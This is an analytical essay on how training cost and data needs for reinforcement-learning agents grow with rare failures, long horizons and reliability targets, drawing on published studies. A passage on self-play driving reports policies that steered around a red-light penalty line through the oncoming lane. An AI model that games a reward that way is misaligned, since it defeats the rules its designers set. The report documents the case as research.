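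The factor of 1/ρ can greatly overstate the difficulty. In the shop with uneven takings and a one-in-a-million failure, ordinary fluctuations multiply the variance by only about 23, because the failure of the business changes the score far more than a slow day does. Even so, a trainer who could remove these fluctuations would save most of the 93 million days.

To do that, the trainer has to know which data are critical. Liu and Feng warn that the network needs near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. Even a recording that ends in a crash may contain a long stretch of driving that had nothing to do with the crash.

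### Failures of many kinds

A long deployment exposes the shop to many hazards besides server failures. If there were ten hazards, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance, the agent could learn about all of them from roughly the same few thousand episodes. Learning is harder when there is a long list of hazards, each rarer than the one before, because there are always more that the agent hasn't encountered.

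Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a very simple learner that fits this case. It memorises everything it sees, responds correctly to any kind of item it has met before, and fails on any new kind. If kind k makes up a share θₖ of all failures, the chance that the next failure after N failures is of an unseen kind is

Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ)^N

because kind k must be absent from the first N failures and then occur. Now suppose that the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), with a greater than 1. Hutter shows that the chance of an unseen kind then falls in proportion to

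N^(−(a−1)/a)

After N failures, the learner has probably seen every kind that makes up more than about 1/N of failures, which is roughly the N^(1/a) most common kinds. The formula gives the combined share of the remaining kinds.

At a = 2, the chance falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of failures, not episodes. It is about 6.9% after 100 failures and 0.69% after 10,000, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many failures. The same cut takes 1,000 times as many at a = 1.5 and about 32 times as many at a = 3. If one episode in 1,000 contains a failure of any kind, 10,000 failures take 10 million episodes.

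Hutter points out that many kinds of data follow such a law, including word frequencies in text, but that doesn't establish that business failures do. With other distributions, learning can be much faster. If there are 100 equally common kinds of failure, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind drops to 1% after about 460 failures. If the frequencies fall exponentially along the list, cutting that chance tenfold takes only about ten times as many failures.

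A trainer who doesn't know the distribution can still estimate the chance of an unseen kind from the record of past failures. The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If a record of 200 failures includes 14 kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 7%. The estimate works because the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in N failures is

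Σ Nθₖ(1 − θₖ)^(N−1)

Dividing by N gives Hutter's expression for the chance that, after N − 1 failures, the next one is of a new kind. Hutter notes that his model is formally the same as one used to estimate the chance of discovering a new species.

However, the estimate applies only to failures that the training episodes can produce. One-day episodes in a healthy shop will never include the surplus-stock collapse or the new customs law. A low Good–Turing estimate means that more episodes of the same kind are unlikely to produce a new kind of failure.

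Hutter's learner also makes no use of similarities between kinds of failure, though a better learner could. Keeping some cash in reserve protects a shop against a late delivery, a broken freezer and a bad month, so an agent that learns to do this after two of them is ready for the third. It may therefore make more sense to count failures that call for the same precaution as one kind. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) extends Hutter's work to data built from a hierarchy of shared rules. On such data, a learner's success depends on how many rules it can infer from its examples, and the error stays high for a while before dropping steeply. If failures have shared causes that an agent can infer, Hutter's law may overestimate how many episodes the agent needs to learn from them.

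### Forgetting a failure that no longer happens

The calculations so far assume that an agent keeps whatever it has learned. A neural network that continues to train may forget how to avoid costly failures, because once it avoids them, its new data no longer includes any. After the shop agent starts making backups every night, the server still fails about once in 1,000 days, but the failures cost nothing. The agent's recent experience then includes paying for backups but no losses from lacking one.

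Most training methods make the agent occasionally try other actions. If the agent skips the backup at random on 1% of days, it loses the business about once in 100,000 episodes. Many methods train on a store of recent experience. If the store held the last 10,000 days, it would contain such a loss less than 10% of the time.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this kind of forgetting in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first released in 2016, using a game they designed for the purpose. A player on a hillside earns more the higher they stand, but falls off if they go too far. The solution is to walk uphill below a certain height and downhill above it. The researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network. It quickly learned to stay away from the edge, but with more training it drifted into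 walking uphill everywhere and fell off again. On a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the failure rate also leveled off above zero.

A bigger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it has no effect once the falls have left the stored data. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling stored catastrophes more often than their share of the data, and found no improvement over the ordinary DQN.

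The paper's own solution was a second network, the "fear model", trained to predict whether a catastrophe was only a few steps away. It kept its examples of dangerous states permanently and trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. The training method then lowered the estimated value of an action in proportion to the predicted danger. With the fear model, every agent in the hillside game stopped falling within 14 runs. Results on Atari games were less consistent. In Asteroids the agents died less and scored more, while in Seaquest they scored more but died about as often as before.

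The fear model also had to flag danger early enough for the agent to avoid it. Five steps of warning were enough on the hillside, but a pole five steps from falling was often impossible to save, so the researchers extended that warning to 20 steps. To prevent the collapse caused by surplus stock, a fear model for the shop would need to flag states as dangerous months before the collapse.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found direct evidence that continued training causes relapses. They trained an agent to play Pong, a simple tennis game, and counted moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. A person watched for about four hours and blocked every attempt to move it there. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking. The agent received a penalty for each blocked attempt.

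Saunders and colleagues measured how often the agent still attempted the forbidden move after it had mastered the game. While training continued, it made 0.012 attempts per episode when it sampled actions from its learned probabilities, and 0.079 when it always took the most probable action. With learning switched off, the rates fell to 0.003 and 0 respectively. During continued training, the probability of the forbidden move fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten.

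An agent can't forget in this way after its training has ended. But learning about very rare failures takes a lot of training, during which the agent may forget how to avoid failures it learned about earlier. New examples of a failure also become scarcer as the agent gets better at avoiding it. The Pong agent at first attempted the forbidden move once in every 166 observations, but after 200,000 frames of play it did so only about once in every 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculated that, at the later rate, a person would have needed 110 days to collect the 120 examples they used to train the classifier.

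A later method, from Shperberg, Liu and Stone's *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), prevents exact repeats of a catastrophic action. It records each such action in a table, along with the state in which the agent took it, and then blocks that action in that state. Several agents can share the table, so none of them repeats a mistake that another has made. In a small test environment, the method led to fewer catastrophes and higher rewards than PPO, on which it builds.

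This works however much the network forgets, but only if the environment consists of separate states that can recur exactly, the table fits in memory, and something tells the agent which action was the catastrophic one. Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge that the real mistake may come many steps before the harm. A shop will also never be in exactly the same state twice. A learned classifier could recognise similar states, as the researchers note, but its errors could let the agent repeat a mistake.

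These experiments used small networks and simple games, so they are weak evidence of how much a large modern agent would forget. But they show that a trainer can't count every failure in a long training run as one the agent still remembers. How much it remembers depends partly on when the failures occurred and whether the training method keeps revisiting them.

### Proving that a car is safe

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of people trying to deal with rare failures through sheer volume of driving. Showing that a finished car is safe is part of the difficulty, and it involves the same arithmetic as learning. If a fleet drives 3/p miles without a death, its developers can be 95% confident that its death rate is below p per mile.

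*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, made this kind of calculation well known. Liu and Feng put the rate for human drivers at about one death per 100 million miles. To be confident that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars almost fourteen years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and a change to their software could make much of the evidence out of date. Measuring a rate this low to within 20% would take about 100 deaths, or 10 billion miles.

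According to Liu and Feng, some commentators want self-driving cars to be up to 100 times safer than human drivers. Confirming a rate of one death per 10 billion miles would take 30 billion miles without a death. Liu and Feng say validation can require hundreds of billions of miles, which they call "intolerably inefficient".

Simulating 300 million miles in Gigaflow, Apple's driving simulator, would cost under $2,500, at less than $5 per million kilometres. The saving over real driving applies only to dangers that the simulator reproduces at about the right frequency.

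### Learning from 9,500 years of driving

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used Gigaflow to test how much an agent could learn from a very large amount of simulated driving. They trained it by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians shared each simulated world, and one neural network controlled them all. The researchers used no recordings of human driving and wrote no special scenarios. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a computer with eight graphics processors.

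By the 3/p rule, a run of 1.6 billion km has a 95% chance of including an event that occurs about once in 3,200 years of driving. The extra training also improved the policy. In one test, a blocked motorway forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. Cars from the far lane sometimes managed to merge after 3 million km of training, and all of them merged reliably after 90 million km. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, took the full 1.6 billion km.

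As the policy improved, uneventful driving made up most of the data, much as Liu and Feng would expect. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples before each update, keeping those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than the value function had predicted. This removes ordinary data without anyone having to define what counts as critical.

Each simulated driver also had different reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against traffic. Because no driver could see the others' weights, every driver had to be ready for reckless behaviour. This mix of driving styles probably also limits forgetting, since dangerous encounters keep occurring however good the policy becomes.

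In a long simulated test, the trained policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. For comparison, the researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. The comparison favors the policy, because the researchers made the test easier than training. They reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements, let the policy act more often, and set every driver on the road, each a copy of the same policy, to put safety first.

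Driving also suits this approach because most of its dangers develop within seconds. A policy that handles each moment well can keep going for years, much as Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot kept going for a million steps. The result is good evidence that short-term skill can protect against random shocks over a long deployment, but it provides little evidence about failures that take months to build up.

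Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that at very low crash rates, extremely rare programming errors in the simulator, whenever present, accounted for most of the remaining incidents. For example, the simulator counted some cars as leaving the road when they crossed gaps between lanes that were less than a millimetre wide and existed only in the map files. The researchers repeatedly watched videos of the incidents, fixed the errors and trained the agent again. Without these fixes, longer training would have given the agent more practice with faults that don't exist on real roads.

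The policy carried over to other simulators, including ones built from recordings of real traffic. In 44,097 short scenarios from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company, it had 187 collisions. By the researchers' own analysis, only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because simulated traffic swerved into the car or the scenario began with a collision. But these scenarios last only 8 to 14 seconds, so they can't confirm the figure of 17.5 years.

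Cusumano-Towner and colleagues didn't test the policy in a real car, and they say claims about the physical world must wait for such tests. Their policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so it doesn't have to detect road users in camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a way to train on images. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the concern that drivers trained by self-play may behave unlike people and fail to coordinate with them safely. Self-play covers only the situations its own agents create, and Go programs still had weaknesses after vast numbers of games against themselves.

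In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the system. Their episodes lasted only 20, 30 or 40 seconds, with bootstrapping at the end of each. They trained one network on 630 years of driving and another, with a different design, on 57 years. On one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, the two networks scored 30 and 29, while the Gigaflow policy scored 93.

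The lower scores don't show how much the smaller volume mattered, because the maps, networks and rewards also differed. Some of the failures had other causes. The researchers did not penalize passing a stop sign, and the policy usually stopped only if another vehicle was coming. The penalty for running a red light applied when a car crossed a line painted across its own lane. In 16% of the red-light violations they examined, the car drove around the line in the oncoming lane. More training under the same rules would not have discouraged this.

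Sisask and colleagues also had to vary how strongly the simulated cars responded to steering and acceleration, without giving the network that information. Before they did, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars handle differently than in the training simulator.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), self-play on 10 training maps led to an at-fault collision rate of 42.8% in one test. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000. With 50,000 maps it was 3.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding human driving data helped when there were few maps. With 100 maps, 30 minutes of it reduced the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%.

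## How training cost grows with task length and reliability

A year-long episode contains 365 times as much experience as a one-day episode, so training cost depends on both the number and the length of episodes. It also depends on how reliable the agent has to be, because small failure rates add up over a long deployment.

### Cotra's multiplier

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, roughly a system that could speed up economic growth tenfold. Her main formula is

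training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. P is the number of parameters in its network, and K and α are constants estimated from earlier research. The model needs K × P^α data points. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change helped. Each data point has to be that long, so doubling H doubles the cost.

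One of Cotra's examples is a network of 3 billion parameters that learns to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does. With an effective horizon length of one hour, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. By the same formula, a one-minute horizon would cut the cost to about $3 million, and a one-month horizon would raise it to more than $140 billion.

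For a transformative AI, Cotra called effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered three ranges:

| Range | Effective horizon length | Median horizon | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

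Cotra's text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but this must be an error, because she says all three ranges span a factor of 1,000. The median training compute for the long range is ten million times that for the short range.

Her case for long horizons rests mainly on people's ability to learn new skills quickly. Natural selection improved this ability over generations that lasted months or years, so it may take that long to tell which of two similar models learns better. But trainers might be able to use shorter horizons, for example by rewarding behaviour that tends to have benefits later, as adults do when they praise children for brushing their teeth.

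Most jobs combine skills with different horizons. Suppose the shop agent needs a million one-day data points to learn its everyday skills. Finding out whether nightly backups are worthwhile takes about 4,300 days, or 12 years, well inside Cotra's long range. If the agent can learn this simple habit from ten data points of that length, the average length of all its data points is only 1.04 days. If it needs 10,000 of them to become resilient to many kinds of failure, the average rises to about 44 days.

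Cotra also considers a pattern in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon length is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. In the 80% case, the longest skills account for more than half of the 15 minutes, although only about one data point in two million is that long.

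An agent may also do well without mastering the longest-horizon skills. Cotra notes that OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a strategy game with matches of about 20 minutes, trained with a horizon of about two minutes. Its excellent combat tactics made up for its mediocre strategy over the whole match. If an agent already wins most of its matches, a score based on wins provides little training signal for improving its long-term play.

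### Spreading credit over more steps

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman directly tested how the amount of data an agent needs grows with the horizon. Their agent labelled one handwritten digit per step and earned a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Each digit was drawn at random, so the agent's labels had no effect on later steps.

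The researchers kept this task the same and changed only the discount factor, which controls how far back the training method spreads credit for each reward. They set

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

where h is the horizon, and varied h from 1 to 256 steps. At h = 1, γ is zero, and each reward counts only for the label that earned it.

A longer horizon makes learning noisier. The method judges each label by the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which only r₀ depends on that label. If the rewards vary independently with variance σ², the irrelevant terms add a variance of

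σ²(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = σ²γ² / (1 − γ²) = σ²(h − 2 + 1/h) / 4

This is zero at h = 1 and close to σ²h/4 when h is large. Hilton and colleagues derive the same pattern for the variance of the gradient that adjusts the network. That variance is approximately a fixed term from the task itself plus a term proportional to h − 2 + 1/h from crediting the wrong actions. Averaging over ten times as much data cancels a tenfold increase in variance, so the number of steps needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount roughly proportional to the horizon.

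The number of steps agents needed to reach a 1% failure rate closely followed this rule, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. It ranged from roughly one to six million, so a horizon 256 times as long required far less than 256 times as much data. Cotra's multiplier is a good approximation only when the fixed term is negligible, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is true of any realistic tasks.

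Their experiment also leaves out most of what makes rare failures hard to learn from. Each step is independent of the one before, so nothing can build up over time. The agent doesn't have to explore, and it gets an informative reward at every step. The experiment therefore measures only the cost of assigning credit over a longer period.

Comparing tasks suggests that the other difficulties can matter much more. To use computation efficiently, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits with a horizon of 1. The researchers consider longer delays between actions and rewards a plausible cause, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

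### The cost of fewer failures

In the same paper, Hilton and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to make an agent more reliable at a task of fixed length. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent scores 10 if it collects the coin at the end of a level and 0 if it doesn't. They divided the failure rate by the success rate and compared this ratio with the least computation needed to reach it using a network of any size. The ratio was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.40 in easy mode and −0.48 in hard mode. Reducing it tenfold therefore took about 320 times as much computation in easy mode (10^(1/0.40)) and about 120 times as much in hard mode.

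These figures are consistent with the rule that a failure ten times as rare takes about ten times as many episodes to learn from. They look much worse because the extra computation goes into a larger network as well as more experience. In the group of games that includes CoinRun, the most efficient amount of experience grew as computation raised to a power between about 0.35 and 0.6, so a 320-fold increase in computation means roughly 7 to 32 times as much experience.

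To complete ten levels in a row as reliably as it once completed a single level, an agent has to fail about a tenth as often on each. If the power law continued to hold, that would take 120 to 320 times as much computation. A hundred levels in a row would take about 15,000 to 100,000 times as much.

This extrapolation assumes that failures are independent and that one failure ruins the whole run. The measurements also only go down to failure rates of around 1% in easy mode, and Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the precise exponents. CoinRun's failures are mostly ordinary mistakes, which the agent makes often at first and can practise avoiding, so its results don't show how much training an agent would need to learn about a hazard that is rare from the start.

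### A theorem about long episodes

In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes an agent needs must grow at least in proportion to episode length. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* for environments with a limited number of states and actions, provided the total reward in each episode lies between 0 and 1, however long the episode lasts. Their algorithm finds, with high probability, an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose average total reward is within ε of the best possible.

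The number of episodes the algorithm needs depends on episode length only through logarithms. Increasing the length from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the upper limit on that number by at most eight. The algorithm achieves this by reusing data. Once it has recorded enough outcomes of each action in each state, it can combine them into simulated episodes for policies it has never tried. It only has to compare a finite set of policies, and the data needed grows with the logarithm of the set's size.

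The theorem conflicts less with Cotra's proposal than it seems to, because it counts episodes rather than steps. Each 10,000-step episode contains 100 times as much experience as a 100-step one, so total experience still rises at least a hundredfold if the number of episodes doesn't fall. In Cotra's formula, too, the number of data points stays the same as the horizon grows, but each one takes more compute. The theorem assumes that the agent trains on full-length episodes, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that trains on single days and then works for a year.

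The main problem for rare failures is that an ε-optimal policy may still handle them badly. Suppose an episode is worth 1 if the shop survives and 0 if it fails, and the shop always survives under the best policy. A policy within 0.01 of the best can then fail in up to 1% of episodes. A policy with no defence against a server failure that ruins one episode in a thousand would therefore still be within 0.01 of the best if it made no other mistakes.

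To exclude that policy, the trainer has to set ε below 0.001. The upper limit on the number of episodes grows with 1/ε³, so making ε ten times smaller raises it at least a thousandfold. Other algorithms need fewer episodes when ε is small, but in the worst case, where rewards are very noisy, the number still grows at least as fast as 1/ε² for any algorithm. If rewards are steady except for one rare and ruinous failure, the number needed is closer to the 1/p episodes given by the simple counting rule.

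The limit also grows with the fifth power of the number of states. To predict the shop's collapse from surplus stock, the agent's states must record how far the surplus has built up. If each of the 200 stages of surplus can occur alongside every other condition of the shop, there are 200 times as many states, and the limit rises by a factor of 200⁵, or about 320 billion. The theorem guarantees that this much training is enough, but far less could be needed. Wang and colleagues leave open how much the limit could be lowered.

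### Why the multiplier is hard to use

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use horizon length to work out the cost of training a transformative AI. The review is by a researcher at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

Horizon length is hard to measure. Feedback on how to run a company can take months or years, up to 100 million times as long as feedback on how to balance a pole. But a manager also learns a lot from faster feedback, and nobody knows how to divide the job into skills with known horizons. Researchers could instead estimate the horizon from the results of many training runs, but this requires careful experiments, and even leading laboratories have made mistakes in similar measurements.

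The other reason is that trainers seldom teach a long task from scratch. They can begin with text prediction or easier versions of the task, then use a small amount of long-horizon training. Applying Cotra's multiplier to the full length of the task would therefore overestimate the cost. Epoch suggested giving each phase its own horizon but had not tested this. In the comments, the review's author leans towards shorter horizons, because researchers have already turned many long problems into short ones.

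For rare failures, these savings depend on what the shorter tasks contain. Practice days that start with a healthy shop can teach the agent to set prices, but the agent still needs longer episodes to learn how surplus stock makes the shop collapse.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected transformative AI in the 2050s, which the post considers about twenty years too late. She assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. The choice of horizon made little difference, since using only a model of roughly human brain size with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed the forecast.

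A longer horizon can make training much more expensive even if it delays a forecast only slightly. According to the post, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, including gains from better algorithms. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in cost delays a forecast by only about three years, but someone training an agent today would have to pay a thousand times as much.

The post also uses METR's time horizons to judge which of Cotra's ranges are plausible. But time horizon and effective horizon length are different measures, and a model may learn to complete tasks that take several hours even if its training has a much shorter effective horizon.

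Astral Codex Ten adds that AI may not need horizons of several years, because people can split most long projects into shorter tasks. Splitting works less well for failures that build up slowly. If a different agent ran the shop each month, each could leave the next a little more surplus stock without seeing the danger.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

In reinforcement learning, language models often receive a single score at the end of each attempt, so longer attempts provide less feedback per unit of computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information, while an attempt at a difficult task can run to more than a million tokens. The essay estimates that reinforcement learning on such tasks provides about a millionth as much information per unit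 of computation as pre-training.

A pass-or-fail score provides a full bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. If one attempt in 1,000 fails, each score provides 0.011 bits on average, so the model needs about 88 attempts to get one bit. At a million tokens per attempt, that is 88 million tokens. Bits don't measure importance, however, and learning about a ruinous failure may matter more than learning about many small mistakes.

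In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare training a model more with letting the finished model reason for longer. He found that 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning typically gave the same gain as 100 times as much for reasoning. A forum version of the essay, *How well does RL scale?*, extends this to a rough guess that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that these estimates rest on little data and that training has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve tasks that it couldn't solve before, however long it reasoned.

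More detailed measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each one hour of work by a graphics processor, mostly on training models to solve maths problems. They described the pass rate R on problems held back from training with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

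where C is the computation used and R₀ the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid the computation that produces half the total gain, and B the steepness of the curve.

Their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to data from the first half of the run closely predicted the second half and gave a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem.

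With this model and training data, about 35% of attempts would therefore fail however long training continued. The CoinRun failures kept falling as computation increased, but in that comparison the network could grow too. The ceiling on maths performance also rises with model size, and a larger model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one after a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Many of the remaining failures may come from problems that are too hard for the smaller model, rather than from rare accidents on easy tasks.

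Allowing longer attempts also raised the highest performance that training could reach. When Khatri and colleagues increased the limit on each attempt from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually overtook the one with the shorter limit. A comparison early in training would therefore have favored the shorter limit.

Part of their training method would make it harder for the model to learn to prevent rare failures. Like GRPO, the method compares several attempts at the same problem, and the model learns nothing from them if they all get the same score. If the model fails a task once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no failure 98.4% of the time. The method also permanently drops any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time, because such problems usually remain easy. It could therefore drop this task before the model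 had learned to prevent the failure. Dropping easy problems raised the average pass rate, which the researchers set out to improve.

Khatri and colleagues left multi-turn and agentic tasks to future work, and their curves may not apply to other kinds of task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that similar curves predicted later performance more reliably for some tasks and mixtures of training data than for others.

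They also found that a model's average score can rise while its range of approaches narrows. They compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a model before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In maths, the trained models were usually more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. This narrowing could make an agent less resilient if an unusual failure requires an approach that training has made less likely.

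However, training doesn't always eliminate alternatives. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach not found in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, training raised the chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

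## When skill learned on short tasks carries over to long ones

Training on long episodes takes a lot of compute, so a trainer would need much less if skill learned on short tasks carried over to long ones. Sometimes it does, as when Pardo and colleagues' one-legged robot practised for 200 time steps at a time and then hopped for a million. Succeeding on tasks longer than any in training is called horizon generalisation.

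### Reaching distant goals by way of nearby ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define the term exactly for agents that have to reach a goal. The agent's policy receives the current state s and the goal g, and picks an action. A courier, for example, might be at the station (s) and need to get to the hospital (g). A distance d(s, g) measures how long the trip takes. It can differ between the two directions, since walking uphill is slower than walking down, but it has to obey the triangle inequality,

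d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

which means that going by way of some other place w is never quicker than the best direct trip.

Given a threshold c, such as ten minutes' walk, a policy generalises over the horizon if making the best choices between all pairs of places less than c apart guarantees that it does so between all pairs, however far apart. Many policies lack this property. For example, a courier could know every trip under ten minutes perfectly and still get lost on a longer one.

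Myers and colleagues show that the property follows from another one, planning invariance. A policy is planning-invariant if

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

where π(a | s, g) is the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g, and w is a waypoint that a planner has picked on the way to g. If the best route from the station to the hospital passes the town hall, a planning-invariant courier sets off in the same direction whether the instruction is to go to the hospital or to the town hall. Being given the next waypoint makes no difference.

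The proof works by doubling. Suppose such a courier makes the best choices on every trip shorter than c, and the goal is a little less than 2c away. Some waypoint on the best route is less than c from both the start and the goal. The courier takes the same first step towards the goal as towards the waypoint, and that step is right because the waypoint is less than c away. The same reasoning applies to the steps that follow, so the courier makes the best choices on every trip shorter than 2c, and therefore on every trip shorter than 4c, 8c and so on. If c is ten minutes, ten doublings extend this to trips of about a week.

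A developer can build an agent with this property by using a neural network whose distance estimates always obey the triangle inequality by design. The agent then takes whichever action leaves the shortest estimated distance to the goal. If the network has learned that B is five minutes from A and C is five minutes from B, its estimate for the trip from A to C can't exceed ten minutes, even if that trip never appeared in training.

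The proof holds only if the agent does well on short trips everywhere. Myers and colleagues claim generalisation to new pairs of states, but not to states the agent has never visited. Planning invariance alone isn't enough. A random policy is planning invariant, because it ignores its goal and so a waypoint never changes what it does, but it is bad at reaching nearby goals.

Real agents succeed less often each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for an agent with the triangle inequality built in and about 0.5 for agents with a looser measure of distance. Myers and colleagues point out that an agent's "reach", its success rate added up over all distances, is infinite when η is 0.5 or above, because each doubling adds twice as much new distance as the one before,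 which is enough to offset the lower success rate.

An agent with infinite reach can still have a very low success rate at any particular distance. Going from one day to a year takes about 8.5 doublings in length. At η = 0.8, an agent that always succeeds over a day would succeed over a year about 15% of the time, and at η = 0.5 about 0.3% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time over a year, it would need an η of nearly 0.99. Assuming a constant η is also optimistic. If an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error at every step, its success rate squares with each doubling, from 90% to 81% to 66%, so η keeps falling.

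The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some skill carried over, and the amount depended on both the training method and the network design, but no method generalised perfectly. In two harder settings, a winding maze and a human-shaped robot, they tested goals up to 50 metres away, and the design based on the triangle inequality again kept more of its success. In the navigation task, apart from the random policy, the agents that gained least from being given a waypoint also did best on goals twice as far away. This fits the theory, but the comparison covered only a handful of methods.

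### The same rules with more moves

In a maze, an agent can aim directly for a goal state, but language-model agents usually have a task to complete instead, and longer tasks often differ from short ones in more than length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated length from difficulty by building tasks that had the same rules and required the same reasoning, and differed only in the number of actions they took. Greater length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable.

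They attribute this to two problems. One is exploration, which is hard on a long task because an untrained agent has little chance of succeeding. An agent that gets each move of a puzzle right 90% of the time completes 20 moves without an error in 12% of attempts, but 45 moves in only 0.9%. The other is credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to success or failure. When the agent receives a single score at the end, one wrong move near the finish counts against all the correct moves before it.

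Kim and colleagues tried two ways of shortening the task from the agent's point of view. Macro actions bundle several moves into one decision, such as filling in three Sudoku cells at once. Subgoals divide the task into parts that the trainer can check separately, such as one 3 × 3 block of the puzzle. According to the general-audience summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, both made training more stable and improved performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

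The agents trained this way could often solve longer versions without further training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a research-software company's summary of the study, reports that models trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. It attributes this to greater accuracy on each move. Over 45 moves, improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per move raises the chance of getting every move right from 64% to 96%.

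### Skills that single steps do not teach

Accuracy on single steps doesn't always carry over so well. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made long tasks by chaining school maths problems so that each answer supplied a number in the next problem. One problem might ask what a babysitter earned, and the next might use that amount to set the price of a wallet. They rewarded only the final answer.

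Their main model, which has 3 billion parameters, solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.8% of chains of three. It actually solved 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues concluded that long chains need extra skills, such as keeping track of earlier answers, and they described accuracy along a chain with the formula

sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

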